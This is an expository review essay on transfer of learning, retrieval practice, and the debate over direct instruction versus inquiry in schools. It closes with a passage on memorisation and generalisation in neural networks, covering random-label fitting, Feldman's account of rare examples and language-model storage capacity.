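People can memorise a solution, understand it and still not think of it when they need it. Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak (1980) asked people to memorise three stories, one of them about a general trying to capture a fortress. The roads to it are mined and a large force would set off the mines, so the general sends small groups down many roads to meet at the fortress at the same time. The participants then had to work out how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions.

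*Cognitive Psychology and Situated Learning*, a review of research on transfer, reports that only 20% of participants found this answer when nobody mentioned the stories, compared with 92% when they were given a hint that an earlier story might help. The participants plainly remembered the story and could apply it, but without the hint they mostly lacked a reason to think of it while reading about a tumour.

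In later experiments, Gick and Holyoak (1983) had people read two stories of this kind and write down how they were alike. Of those who described the shared idea well, 91% solved the tumour problem without a hint, compared with 30% of those who described it poorly. Comparing examples may help people store an idea so that it comes to mind later. But people who write good descriptions may also be better at solving problems, so the gap between the groups probably overstates the effect. Still, in related experiments, reading two stories worked better than reading one.

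Results like these have led some psychologists to think that transfer hardly ever happens. In *Rethinking Transfer* (1999), Bransford and Schwartz quote Douglas Detterman's conclusion that it is rare and depends on how similar two situations are, but they object that most experiments test people alone, with no chance to look anything up or try again. They asked fifth-graders and college students to plan how to save bald eagles from extinction, and both groups wrote inadequate plans. But when asked what they would want to know first, the fifth-graders mostly asked about individual eagles, such as what they eat, while the college students asked about ecosystems, predators and whether the threats had changed.

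Bransford and Schwartz took this as a sign that schooling had prepared the older students to learn about eagles without teaching them the answer. Ten-year-olds and college students differ in many ways besides schooling, including age, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of schooling. Still, a test that scored only finished solutions would have missed the difference between the two groups.

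### Rereading and recalling

On retention, the evidence is more favourable to one part of the old recitation.

In *Test-Enhanced Learning* (2006), Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke asked 120 university students to read short passages on scientific topics. After reading a passage for seven minutes, the students spent another seven minutes either rereading it or writing down everything they could remember, without being told what they had missed. Students tested five minutes later recalled 81% of the ideas in passages they had reread and 75% of those in passages they had tried to recall. Those tested after a week remembered more from the passages they had tried to recall (56%) than from those they had reread (42%).

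A second experiment, with 180 students, used four practice periods of five minutes each:

| Practice | Ideas recalled after 5 minutes | Ideas recalled after a week |
|---|---|---|
| Read in all four periods | 83% | 40% |
| Read in three, recall in one | 78% | 56% |
| Read in one, recall in three | 71% | 61% |

The students who read in all four periods got through the passage about 14 times, and those who read in only one period got through it about three times. The students who read it more remembered less of it a week later. Yet those who had read in all four periods were the most confident that they would remember it.

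This is retrieval practice, studying by trying to recall material. Unlike pupils in recitation, Roediger and Karpicke's students got credit for ideas in any wording, and the passages they studied made sense to begin with. But the Boston pupils who closed their books and named the capes from memory were also practising recall, which probably helped them remember the capes, unless they were simply following their neighbours' voices.

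Teachers who quiz pupils at the end of the lesson may conclude that rereading works better, even though pupils who recalled the material instead will know more of it the following week.

### Recall practice and inference

In *Retrieval Practice Produces More Learning than Elaborative Studying with Concept Mapping* (2011), Karpicke and Janell Blunt tested whether recall practice helps students do more than repeat what a text says. In their first experiment, 80 students studied a science text in one of four ways. Some read it once, some read it in four periods, and some drew a concept map, a diagram that links ideas with labelled lines. The rest read the text, wrote down what they could recall, then did both again. The test a week later had questions whose answers the text stated directly and questions that required students to connect several statements.

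Students who had practised recall scored 67% across factual and inference questions, compared with 45% for those who had drawn concept maps. The recall group did better on both types of question. In a second experiment, 101 of 120 students did better on material they had practised recalling than on material they had mapped. The advantage held even when the final test was to draw a concept map from memory.

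A simple explanation for the result is that people reason with what is already in memory, as Willingham points out. The result is surprising if making connections while studying is what prepares people to make them later. Suppose a text explains that sea otters have no blubber, that air trapped in their fur keeps them warm, and that oil mats fur. A week later, students are asked why an oil spill may kill an otter by cold when a seal with thick blubber survives. The text doesn't answer this directly, but a student who remembers the three facts can put them together in a few seconds, while one who drew an excellent diagram but has forgotten about the trapped air cannot. Writing down a whole text from memory also makes students find an order in which one idea leads to the next, which may help them recall the ideas later.

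The experiments may not have tested concept mapping fairly. The students drew their maps with the text in front of them, so they could make the links without remembering anything, and most had little experience with the technique. Drawing a map from memory would combine concept mapping with recall. Still, the experiments show that an activity can look more thoughtful than recall but leave students remembering less.

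Steven Pan and Timothy Rickard's meta-analysis, *Transfer of Test-Enhanced Learning* (2018), combines the results of 122 experiments with more than 10,000 participants. It compares practising recall with going over the material again. On tests that differed in some way from the practice, recall had an average advantage of 0.40 standard deviations, which would put a typical person in the recall group ahead of about 66% of the other group. Much of this is near transfer, such as practising with short answers and then taking a multiple-choice test, but the benefit also extended to questions that required inference or application.

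The benefit varied widely around this average. Recall practice gave little or no benefit for parts of a text that people had read but not tried to recall. It did little when the later test reversed the roles of question and answer. For example, someone who practises "Who patented the telephone in 1876?" gets better at producing "Bell" but may be no better at producing the year. It also did little for problems that people had learned from worked examples. Pan and Rickard found that transfer was most likely when the practice and the later test required the same answer, when the practice had people explain or elaborate, and when people had successfully recalled the material during practice.

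These conditions fit Thorndike's theory quite well. Recalling particular pieces of knowledge makes them easier to remember later. This helps with new questions that need those pieces, but it can't supply a method the learner never had.

### Market arithmetic and school arithmetic in India

The failures of transfer described so far mostly involve pupils who had learned a procedure without much sense of what it was for. Banerjee, Bhattacharjee, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, in *Children's Arithmetic Skills Do Not Transfer between Applied and Academic Mathematics* (2025), found that useful and well-practised arithmetic can also fail to transfer. They studied 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi, and 471 children at nearby schools with no experience of selling.

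The researchers bought goods from the working children in amounts whose prices would be hard to memorize. Suppose potatoes cost 20 rupees a kilogram and a customer asks for 800 grams. A seller might subtract 4 rupees, the price of 200 grams, from 20 and ask for 16, then add the price of some onions and work out the change from a banknote. Nearly all the children handled such sales in their heads. They also did well on imaginary sales and on spoken problems about concrete things. But they had great difficulty with equally hard or even easier sums when these were presented as bare numbers, as they are in school.

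The schoolchildren were more accurate on simple abstract sums, but only 1% correctly answered a market problem that more than a third of the working children solved. Many used slow written methods and had trouble combining operations.

The researchers ruled out memorised prices as an explanation for the sellers' success, as well as help from other people, the greater stress of unfamiliar tests and the incentive of real money. So the sellers weren't rote learners. They could work with new quantities and knew what the numbers stood for, but this did not enable them to complete a page of subtraction. Learning subtraction at school also did not prepare the other children to sell onions.

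Nobody assigned children to markets or classrooms at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. That matters less for the sellers' results, because the same children succeeded at one kind of problem and failed at the other. The theory of identical elements predicts this difference. Subtracting 4 from 20 because 200 grams are missing from a kilogram has few steps in common with multiplying 20 by 0.8 on paper, even though the two are mathematically equivalent. Someone has to show children the connection, and no one had done so at the market or at school.

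### Repetition, recall and lack of meaning

The word "rote" covers three features of learning that can occur separately. A pupil can repeat something many times, recall it from memory, and fail to connect it with anything else. Repetition and recall can help a good deal under the right conditions, but it is hard to find a benefit in the lack of connection.

Repetition builds skill at the repeated task, and people need enough of it before they can apply what they learned to new problems. Early studies of LOGO, a programming language for children, often found that learning it did not improve children's problem-solving elsewhere. According to the National Research Council, many of these studies had not checked whether the children had learned LOGO, and when researchers did check, the children often hadn't learned enough of it. In a later study with more careful teaching, pupils who learned to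 find errors in LOGO programs also got better at correcting written directions for other people. The share of their directions that were correct rose from 33% to 55%.

Repetition can also stop people from looking for a better method. Abraham and Edith Luchins (1970) gave people puzzles in which they had to measure out an amount of water with three jars. With jars holding 21, 127 and 3 units, someone who wants 100 can fill the second jar, pour off enough to fill the first, and then fill the third twice. After five puzzles with this same solution, people had to measure 20 units with jars holding 23, 49 and 3. The familiar method works, since 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but so does 23 − 3. On puzzles like this, 74% of the adults who had done the five practice puzzles used the long method, compared with none of those who had skipped them. The adults understood what they were doing with the water, so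 it was the repeated practice that kept them from using the shorter method.

Recall from memory has the strongest evidence, as long as the learner has something worth recalling and can recall it with some success. McNeil, Jordan, Viegut and colleagues apply this to arithmetic in their review *What the Science of Learning Teaches Us About Arithmetic Fluency* (2025), which treats memorising facts and reasoning about numbers as mutually supportive. They recommend that teachers explain important strategies and ideas, give pupils well-planned recall practice, leave time for discussion, and introduce timed practice only after pupils can answer accurately. A child who works out 8 + 7 as 8 + 2 + 5 can then practise until 15 comes to mind at once, and still has the method if memory fails. This is close to Brownell's 1935 view that practice should follow understanding. The review draws on studies of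 the separate parts of this advice, so the evidence for the full sequence is less direct than the evidence for recall practice.

Material without meaning is harder to remember as well as harder to use. Hermann Ebbinghaus, who began the experimental study of memory by testing himself, reported in 1885 that learning stanzas of Byron's *Don Juan* took him about a tenth of the effort of learning an equally long series of nonsense syllables. He was the only subject, and the verse's rhyme and rhythm may also have helped, but the difference is very large.

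People often remember arbitrary material by giving it a meaning. The National Research Council describes a college student who practised repeating strings of digits for well over a year and increased his span from about seven digits to more than 70. He knew a lot about running and learned to hear the digits as race times, so that 3591 became a mile in 3 minutes 59.1 seconds. When the experimenters switched to letters, he could repeat only about seven.

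## Do students learn more by investigating or by being taught directly?

The modern case for direct instruction starts from the limit on how much people can hold in mind at once. The college student who used race times got around this limit for digits but not for letters. In *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work* (2006), the educational psychologists Kirschner, Sweller and Clark argued that beginners learn more when a teacher fully explains ideas and procedures than when they have to discover them. They were criticizing a range of methods, including discovery learning, inquiry and problem-based learning, in which students learn a subject by working through cases.

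### Working memory and cognitive load

Working memory holds whatever a person is thinking about. Kirschner and colleagues put its capacity for new material at about seven items, or perhaps only four, and suggest it may be just two or three when people have to work on the items as well as hold them. People lose almost all new material within 30 seconds unless they rehearse it. Neither limit applies to things they already know well. After a brief look, expert chess players are much better than beginners at reproducing a position from a real game, but no better when the pieces are placed randomly. So a large part of their skill seems to be a store of familiar positions.

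Sweller's cognitive load theory applies these findings to lessons. The load of a task depends on how many new things the learner has to consider at once. Learning the symbols of the periodic table is a light load, since a pupil can learn each one separately. Rearranging an equation is a heavy load for a beginner, because every move depends on all the terms.

Searching for a solution adds to the load on working memory. A beginner solving 3(x + 4) = 27 must keep track of the equation, the goal of getting x alone, the allowed moves and the result of each move they consider. They may reach x = 5 after a few false starts without noticing which moves helped. A pupil who reads a solution that divides both sides by 3 and then subtracts 4 can think about why the division comes first.

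In an experiment by Sweller, Robert Mawer and Walter Howe (1982), people solved problems without learning from them. They had to turn one number into another using only two moves, multiplying by 3 and subtracting 69. To get from 60 to 264, for example, they went through 180, 111 and 333. The solution to every problem was to alternate the two moves. Most people solved the problems easily, but few noticed the pattern, because they found each move by comparing the current number with the goal.

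The main evidence for the theory is the worked-example effect. In a typical experiment, one group solves a set of problems while another studies the same problems with full solutions, and then both groups take the same test. Sweller and Graham Cooper found in 1985 that algebra students did better after studying the solutions. Kirschner and colleagues list replications with many kinds of learners and materials. These are strong experiments because the groups differ in only one respect.

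The effect depends on the learner, however. In 2001 Slava Kalyuga, Sweller and two colleagues trained apprentices to write programs for controlling electrical circuits. Worked examples were better at first, but once the apprentices had more experience, they learned more by solving problems, which is called the expertise reversal effect. Someone who can already solve 3(x + 4) = 27 gains little from reading a solution and has to spend effort matching it to what they know. Worked examples can also fail beginners if the layout is confusing, for instance if a pupil has to look back and forth between a diagram and a separate explanation.

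Students may misjudge how much guidance they need. Clark's reviews, which Kirschner and colleagues cite, describe weaker students who chose less guided courses, liked them and learned less. In some experiments, weaker students scored lower after an unguided course than before it.

### How much help does inquiry include?

Hmelo-Silver, Duncan and Chinn replied in *Scaffolding and Achievement in Problem-Based and Inquiry Learning* (2007). They accepted that there is little evidence for unguided discovery, but denied that inquiry and problem-based learning are unguided. Both rely on scaffolding, which is support that lets learners do tasks that would otherwise be too hard. Medical students working on a case, for example, keep a whiteboard with columns for the facts, their hypotheses, what they still need to find out and what to do next. A program for modelling pollution in a stream doesn't let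 pupils build a model until they have planned it. Teachers may also give a short lecture once students have run into a problem that calls for one.

The whiteboard reduces how much students have to hold in mind. So an experiment that compares students given worked examples with students given no help at all is weak evidence against this kind of inquiry.

Sweller, Kirschner and Clark (2007) answered in *Why Minimally Guided Teaching Techniques Do Not Work* that scaffolding is better than nothing, but that a complete solution is "the ultimate scaffold" and better still. It doesn't follow that a complete solution is better than partial help just because partial help is better than none. The expertise reversal effect shows that more help can be worse for people who know a lot, and experiments have to test whether a full solution is best for a particular group of beginners.

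Both sides cited research on medical schools. Kirschner and colleagues pointed to a 1993 review in which students on problem-based courses scored lower on basic science and studied for more hours. Those students did better on clinical performance but ordered more unnecessary tests. Hmelo-Silver and colleagues pointed to a 2003 meta-analysis that found no difference in factual knowledge and a moderate advantage for problem-based courses in applying it. Many of these studies compared students who had chosen different schools, so the students may have differed from the start.

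### Project Follow Through

The largest trial of direct instruction was Project Follow Through, which the US government began in the late 1960s for poor children from kindergarten to third grade. Communities chose from several teaching models, and evaluators compared their pupils with other children nearby. One model was Direct Instruction, the scripted lessons that Engelmann developed with Wesley Becker. Other models gave children much more choice over what they did.

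In the main evaluation, which Abt Associates published in 1977, the Direct Instruction pupils had the best overall results in basic skills. They also did well on tests of problem-solving and measures of self-esteem, which critics of scripted teaching had not expected. By the end of third grade, their average scores were close to the national average in mathematics, spelling and language, and somewhat below it in reading.

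In 1978, Ernest House and three colleagues argued that the evaluation's tests favoured models that concentrated on basic skills, and that the comparison children were often unlike the pupils in the programme. Results for the same model also varied a great deal between communities. These problems seriously weaken any ranking of the models. The evaluation is still decent evidence that carefully planned direct teaching can help young children learn to read and calculate, but it did not test modern guided inquiry.

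Becker and Russell Gersten followed up some of the Direct Instruction pupils in fifth and sixth grade. The pupils were still ahead of comparable children, especially in word reading, spelling and mathematical problem-solving, but they had lost ground against the national average since leaving the programme.

### Klahr and Nigam's ramps

Klahr and Nigam's *The Equivalence of Learning Paths in Early Science Instruction* (2004) studied a narrower skill under closer control. They taught 112 third- and fourth-graders to design a fair experiment by changing one thing at a time. The children had two ramps and could vary the slope, the surface, the length of the run and the ball. To find out whether slope matters, a child should make one ramp steep and the other shallow and keep everything else the same. If the balls also differ, the child can't tell whether the slope or the ball made one roll farther.

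In the direct-instruction group, the teacher showed good and bad comparisons, asked the children whether each one would give a definite answer, and explained why or why not. Children in the discovery group used the same ramps to design their own experiments, without examples or feedback. Afterwards, 77% of the direct-instruction group could reliably design fair experiments, compared with 23% of the discovery group.

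About a week later, the children judged science-fair posters made by other pupils, a less structured task that tested whether they could transfer what they had learned. Those who had learned the method from the teacher did as well as those who had discovered it. This is evidence against the belief that people understand an idea better if they find it for themselves. But only a dozen children had discovered the method, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference in quality.

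The physicist Richard Hake complained that people rarely define terms such as "discovery learning" by what teachers do. He quoted Klahr and Nigam's description of their discovery group, in which the teacher only suggested a learning objective. Few supporters of inquiry would recommend so little guidance. The direct-instruction lesson included questions about possible experiments, so it was far from a lecture.

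Dean and Kuhn (2007), in *Direct instruction vs. discovery*, studied the same skill in children of the same age over a longer period. One group worked for about ten weeks on problems that called for fair experiments, a second had a direct lesson before the same work, and a third had only the lesson. The lesson alone did not produce lasting skill, and children who practised for weeks could acquire the skill without it. So Klahr and Nigam's result shows which method is faster over a session or two, which matters to a teacher with little time, but not which method leaves children more skilled by the end of term.

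### What the meta-analyses compare

The meta-analyses, which cover hundreds of studies, seem to contradict each other because their comparison groups differ. *Does Discovery-Based Instruction Enhance Learning?* (Alfieri, Brooks and colleagues, 2011) analysed discovery with and without help separately. Erin Furtak and colleagues (2012) looked at inquiry in science lessons, Ard Lazonder and Ruth Harmsen (2016) at guidance during inquiry, and Jean Stockard and colleagues (2018) at Engelmann's programmes. The last column gives the average difference in standard deviations.

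| Meta-analysis | Studies | What it compares | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alfieri and colleagues, first analysis | 164 in both analyses together | Unassisted discovery and explicit teaching | 0.38 in favour of explicit teaching |
| Alfieri and colleagues, second analysis | As above | Assisted discovery and other methods, including unassisted discovery | 0.30 in favour of assisted discovery |
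| Furtak and colleagues | 37 | Inquiry and traditional science lessons | 0.50 in favour of inquiry |
| Lazonder and Harmsen | 72 | Inquiry with more guidance and with less | 0.50 in favour of more guidance |
| Stockard and colleagues | 328 | Direct Instruction and other programmes | Roughly 0.5 to 0.7 in favour of Direct Instruction in the main school subjects |

Alfieri's first analysis is strong evidence against leaving students to investigate without help. The second supports helping students to investigate, but it doesn't show that assisted discovery beats explicit teaching by 0.30, because some of the comparison groups were also investigating without help. *Let's talk evidence* (de Jong, Lazonder and colleagues, 2023), a review by 13 researchers who favour inquiry, omits this when it summarises the result as an advantage over explicit instruction.

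Furtak and colleagues found that inquiry worked better when teachers led the activities than when students did, by an effect size of about 0.40. Lazonder and Harmsen also found that guidance helped, and that every type, from a simple prompt to a full explanation, improved learning by a similar amount. But their study did not test whether inquiry is better than direct teaching, because all the groups were doing inquiry.

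de Jong and colleagues object that Stockard's team did not classify the teaching in the comparison groups. They recorded only whether a group followed the school's usual curriculum or some experimental one, so nobody can tell from the analysis what kind of teaching did worse. Most of the studies were also about reading, mathematics, language and spelling, while the dispute over inquiry is mainly about science.

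This objection is fair, but it also applies to much of the evidence for inquiry. "Traditional" science teaching may mean a dull textbook and a hurried lecture, which is not what Engelmann or Rosenshine recommended. Carefully designed courses of inquiry and of direct instruction can both beat that kind of teaching, even if neither is better than the other.

Trials that put similar care into both methods are therefore more informative. David Schuster and four colleagues (2018) designed matching direct-instruction and inquiry lessons on light and motion. They taught them in summer courses over five years, with more than 100 students a year, and found no significant difference in what the students learned. Norman and Judith Lederman tried direct, inquiry and mixed lessons in American and Swedish schools and also found no difference. Two trials can't rule out small effects, but they suggest that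 the quality of a lesson matters more than which method it uses.

### Trying a problem before the lesson

Manu Kapur, a learning scientist, has argued that giving beginners a problem before teaching them how to solve it can be a good idea, even if searching for a solution overloads them. In what he calls productive failure, students spend a lesson trying to solve a problem that is beyond them, and then the teacher explains the standard solution.

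In an experiment Kapur published in 2014, ninth-graders in India learned about standard deviation, which measures how spread out a set of numbers is. One group first tried to invent ways of measuring how consistent some football players were from year to year. They might compare the best year with the worst, then notice that this ignores the years between. The other group had the lesson first and worked on the problem afterwards. Both groups did about equally well on routine calculations, but the students who tried the problem first did better on questions about concepts and on applying what they had learned to new problems. Kapur and a colleague later combined 53 studies that compared the two orders and found an average advantage of 0.36 standard deviations for attempting the problem first.

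Kapur's explanation is that a failed attempt reminds students of what they already know and shows them what their own ideas leave out. They then learn the formula as the answer to a question they already have. Bransford and Schwartz similarly argue that some experiences prepare people to learn even if they don't provide the answer. Hmelo-Silver and colleagues report an experiment by Schwartz and Taylor Martin in which ninth-graders who had first explored statistical problems learned more from a later lecture than those who had first had a teacher explain a worked example.

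Some studies of this kind are not good tests. In an earlier experiment by Schwartz and Bransford, students who had tried to explain data from research on memory learned more from a lecture than students who had read a summary. Sweller and colleagues objected in 2007 that only the first group had seen the data. They wanted both groups to have the data, with one analysing it and the other reading a good analysis.

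Other experiments have favoured explanation first. Ashman, Kalyuga and Sweller (2020) taught primary pupils to work out the energy efficiency of light bulbs, and pupils who received the explanation before the problems did better. The researchers suggest that the best order depends on how many new things the learner has to consider at once. That could explain the conflicting results, since Kapur's students could at least compare numbers before they knew the formula. But this explanation is hard to test unless researchers measure this number beforehand, because they could otherwise call a task complex whenever explanation first produced better results.

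Productive failure counts against the claim that beginners should always see the solution first. It doesn't support leaving students to discover the answer themselves, because the teacher explains it in the end.

### The exchange of 2022 to 2024

Lin Zhang, Paul Kirschner, William Cobern and John Sweller revived the dispute in 2022 when they wrote that there was an "evidence crisis" in science education policy. They argued that American science standards rested almost entirely on evaluations of whole programmes, while correlations in large surveys and controlled experiments mostly went against inquiry. Cobern had worked with Schuster on the trial that found no difference.

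de Jong and colleagues replied in 2023 that Zhang's group had picked a few experiments and ignored most of the meta-analyses. They cited one review with 42 controlled comparisons of more and less inquiry, of which 55% favoured more and only one favoured less. They also caught some misreadings. Zhang's group had cited a meta-analysis of 72 studies on teaching children to design fair experiments as showing no advantage for inquiry. It also showed no advantage for teaching the rule explicitly. The average effect was 0.58 in studies that taught the rule and 0.65 in those that didn't, a difference well within the margin of error.

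The two groups also disagreed about surveys. In the 2015 round of PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, pupils who reported more inquiry in their science lessons tended to have lower scores. De Jong's group answered that scores rise with a moderate amount of inquiry and fall with a lot. In one analysis, teacher-guided inquiry was associated with higher scores in all 16 regions where it could be examined. Neither pattern can show what caused the scores, because pupils may count following a recipe in the laboratory as inquiry, and teachers may give more practical work to struggling classes.

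In *Response to De Jong et al.'s (2023) paper "Let's talk evidence"*, Sweller, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued that the meta-analyses mix controlled experiments with evaluations of whole programmes, and that de Jong's group had no theory of why inquiry should work or when to use it. They also wrongly accused the group of justifying inquiry solely by programme evaluations. The 2023 review has a section on controlled studies, though some of these may not meet Sweller's standard.

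In July 2024, de Jong, Lazonder and colleagues replied in *Beyond inquiry or direct instruction* that inquiry does have a basis in theories of how people think and how they learn from each other. They again denied that the data show direct instruction to be better overall, and argued that good teaching always involves several strategies.

### What counts as a fair test?

Much of the disagreement is about which studies to trust. Sweller's side thinks a fair test assigns students at random and changes only one thing between groups. In a 1989 experiment, students discussed why red blood cells burst in pure water and shrink in salt water, then read a text about osmosis, the process responsible. They learned more than students who had discussed an unrelated problem. Sweller and colleagues said in 2007 that this was the wrong comparison, and that the other students should have spent the same time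 reading the blood-cell problem with a clear explanation. They were sure that students given the explanation would learn more, but they had no result to support this prediction.

The demand is reasonable when the question is whether explaining a solution works better than having students look for it. A new course often comes with new materials, researchers in the classroom and extra training for teachers, and any of these could improve results. Teachers and students may also try harder because they know they are part of something new.

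de Jong and colleagues reply that real teaching combines many elements, and that this is true of direct instruction too. They count longer trials in ordinary classrooms as important evidence, even when the comparison group simply has its usual lessons, because teachers and pupils are used to those lessons and may be good at them. An experiment that removes the teacher's help to isolate the effect of searching may be well controlled and still test a method that nobody wants to use. On the other hand, when an inquiry course includes explanations, its success doesn't show that the investigating was what helped.

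The two sides also tend to measure different things. Jill Barshay, who covered the exchange for The Hechinger Report, observed that critics of inquiry were mostly concerned with content and skills, and its defenders with understanding of concepts. Testing whether pupils can calculate a standard deviation may well favour a different lesson from testing whether they know what it measures, as happened in Kapur's experiment.

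### Delayed tests

Short experiments that test students on the same day could give misleading results about inquiry and direct instruction, as they do about rereading and recall. De Jong and colleagues cite a classroom study in which direct instruction led to fewer errors during learning but worse results on a delayed test. They also cite research on college mathematics in which weaker students got better grades in later courses if they had taken an inquiry-based course rather than a lecture course. The type of course made no difference to the later grades of average and strong students.

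The largest study of lasting effects in this literature comes from a big school district in Michigan, where Robert Geier and colleagues compared 1,803 middle-school pupils who had taken guided inquiry units with 17,562 pupils in other schools. The inquiry pupils did better on the state's science test, by 0.44 standard deviations in the first group and 0.37 in a larger second group. Hmelo-Silver and colleagues report that the gains appeared up to a year and a half after the units and were larger for pupils who had taken more of them. This is better evidence than most because the researchers hadn't written the test and pupils took it long after the lessons. But the schools were not randomly assigned, and the units also brought new materials and technology.

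Some evidence also suggests that the benefits of direct instruction last. Stockard and colleagues found that its effects declined little after the teaching stopped, which fits the follow-up of the Follow Through pupils.

Research in 2025 focused more on combining the methods than on choosing between them. *Why not have the best of both worlds?* (de Jong, Georgiou and colleagues, 2025) discusses how designers of inquiry lessons could use explicit guidance, modelling and structured practice. *Science inquiry instruction and direct instruction in authentic primary and secondary classroom contexts* (Sturrock, Woods-McConney and Maor, 2025) examines how teachers use both in everyday science lessons. In *Guided inquiry in school science*, Areepattamannil (2025) reviewed 26 studies and found that guided inquiry with plenty of discussion supported understanding. The link between achievement and how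 often pupils did "inquiry activities" was inconsistent when researchers ignored the quality of the activities. The dispute most needs a trial that gives both methods equal care and then tests pupils on new problems months later, and none of these papers provides one.

### Agreement on beginners

Both sides now agree that beginners need guidance and that students should work more independently as they learn. Sweller and colleagues define explicit instruction for beginners as fully explaining ideas and demonstrating procedures before asking learners to apply them. Their definition allows for discussion, constant questioning by the teacher and, later, open-ended problems. They say they wouldn't mind if others called this sequence a mixture of explicit teaching and inquiry, as long as it was clear when to use each and why.

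de Jong and colleagues likewise recommend direct instruction for facts, such as the chemical formula of water, and for simple procedures, such as calculating the number of atoms in a given amount of it. They would use inquiry for topics that people often misunderstand, such as why water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, provided that students know enough to begin.

They still disagree about how to teach the mountain lesson to students new to the idea. Sweller's side would first explain that air pressure falls with height and that water boils more easily under lower pressure, then have students apply this to a new case, such as a pressure cooker. De Jong's side might have students predict what will happen, heat water at different pressures in a simulation and try to account for the results, with hints or a short explanation when they get stuck. Students in both lessons would have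 to think about the correct explanation and would hear it if they needed it. The dispute is over whether working towards the explanation first makes it more useful later or just uses up time and attention.

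## When does a network that memorises its training data also generalise?

Both sides of the school dispute assume that a pupil who has only memorised the answers will struggle with a new question. In the standard theory of machine learning, even the ability to memorise used to count as a bad sign. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* explains this with the example of fitting a curve to points on a graph. A straight line that passes near ten scattered points will probably come fairly close to an eleventh, while a curve with enough bends to go through all ten exactly may miss the eleventh by a long way.

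Theorists measure how much a type of model can memorise by its VC dimension, the largest number of cases it can fit whatever their labels. If that number is small compared with the training set, a model's error on new cases should be close to its error on the training cases. The theory gives no guarantee about new cases if the model can fit the training set whatever its labels.

### Networks that fit random labels

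Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that ordinary image-recognition networks can fit even random labels. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with one picked at random. A network with about 1.6 million parameters (adjustable numbers) still learned the assigned label of every training image, but it scored 9.8% on new images, about what guessing would give. When trained on the true labels, the same network also got every training image right and scored about 86% on new ones.

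The result held on the larger ImageNet dataset, where a network fitted 95% of about a million random labels from 1,000 categories. Networks could also fit labels attached to images of pure noise. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks fitted the whole training set, and accuracy on new images fell gradually as the share of random labels rose. So a network can memorise false labels and still learn the pattern in the true ones.

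This doesn't contradict the older theory, which implied only that such networks might generalise badly, but the theory can't explain why they generalise well. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) considers whether it could if large networks can in practice represent only simple functions. If that were so, the networks would have made many errors on the randomly labelled training set, but they made almost none.

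A better explanation is the order in which a network learns. Thousands of photographs of ships can all reinforce the same adjustment, while only one photograph reinforces an adjustment that stores its odd label. The essay describes theory and experiments in which networks learn shared patterns faster for this reason. The network may then store the odd cases with little change to how it treats everything else, which researchers call benign overfitting.

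### Why rare cases may have to be memorised

Networks can memorise random labels, and Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that memorising is often necessary for high accuracy. Most large datasets have a few very common kinds of case and many rare ones. Suppose a network is learning to sort animals into birds and mammals from thousands of photographs of sparrows and a single photograph of a kiwi. Nothing about the sparrows suggests that a round, shaggy animal without visible wings is a bird, so the network has to memorise the label of that one photograph to classify later kiwis correctly.

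Feldman defined memorisation by comparing a network trained with an example to one trained without it:

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[h(x_i)=y_i] - \Pr[h^{\setminus i}(x_i)=y_i]$$

Here $x_i$ is the example, $y_i$ is its label, $h$ is a network trained on the whole dataset, and $h^{\setminus i}$ is one trained on everything except that example. If networks correctly label the kiwi 95% of the time when trained with it and 10% of the time when trained without it, the value is 0.85. A sparrow would have a value near zero, because networks can learn to label it from the other sparrows.

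An algorithm can't tell from a single photograph of a kiwi whether more kiwis will turn up. Memorising a case that never recurs does little harm, while ignoring every case that appears only once adds many errors. Feldman worked out an example with 50,000 training cases drawn from 50,000 kinds, where the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent as the first, and so on. About 17% of the training cases are the only ones of their kind. An algorithm that doesn't fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible rate, which is about 15% if there are ten labels.

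*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) found support for this in trained networks. Some of the images they had memorised were outliers or had wrong labels, but others clearly improved accuracy on similar-looking test images. Feldman also pointed to training methods that protect privacy by limiting the influence of any single example. On photographs of house numbers, a model trained with one such method scored 82.7%, compared with 92.8% when trained normally. These methods also add random noise, so the lack of memorisation may not explain the whole gap.

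In Feldman's argument, memorising helps with near transfer, from one kiwi to another. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare cases can also help when their features appear in new combinations.

### How much can a language model memorise?

Random data also let researchers measure how much a model stores. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on random sequences of 64 tokens, each picked from 2,048 possibilities. Specifying each token takes 11 bits, so a sequence contains 704 bits. If a trained model gives each correct token a probability of one half, specifying the sequence takes only one more bit per token, or 64 bits in total, so the model must have stored the other 640.

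The total amount stored rose with the size of the dataset and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a million parameters can hold about 5,000 of these sequences. An earlier estimate based on invented facts was about 2 bits per parameter, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two into a range of 2 to 4.

Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters whose training text took up about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 3.6 gigabytes, or roughly a two-thousandth of the size of that text. The models used to measure capacity had at most 20 million parameters, so this estimate is a long extrapolation. But even allowing for how well text compresses, such a model could hold only a small part of its training text.

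Morris and colleagues measured how much models trained on real text knew about particular passages, excluding what a stronger model would know about the language in general. As the training set grew, small models stored more about particular passages until they reached capacity. After that, they stored less about particular passages and got better at predicting new text. This may be because a model without room for each passage has to store what the passages have in common. When the training set was large enough and had no duplicates, models could complete passages from it no more often than passages they had never seen.

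### Grokking in a table of sums

Morris and colleagues call this change "grokking", but they produced it by adding data. The term originally described a network memorising a small dataset and then, after much more training on the same data, starting to generalise. Alethea Power and colleagues reported this in 2022. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains what happens inside such a network.

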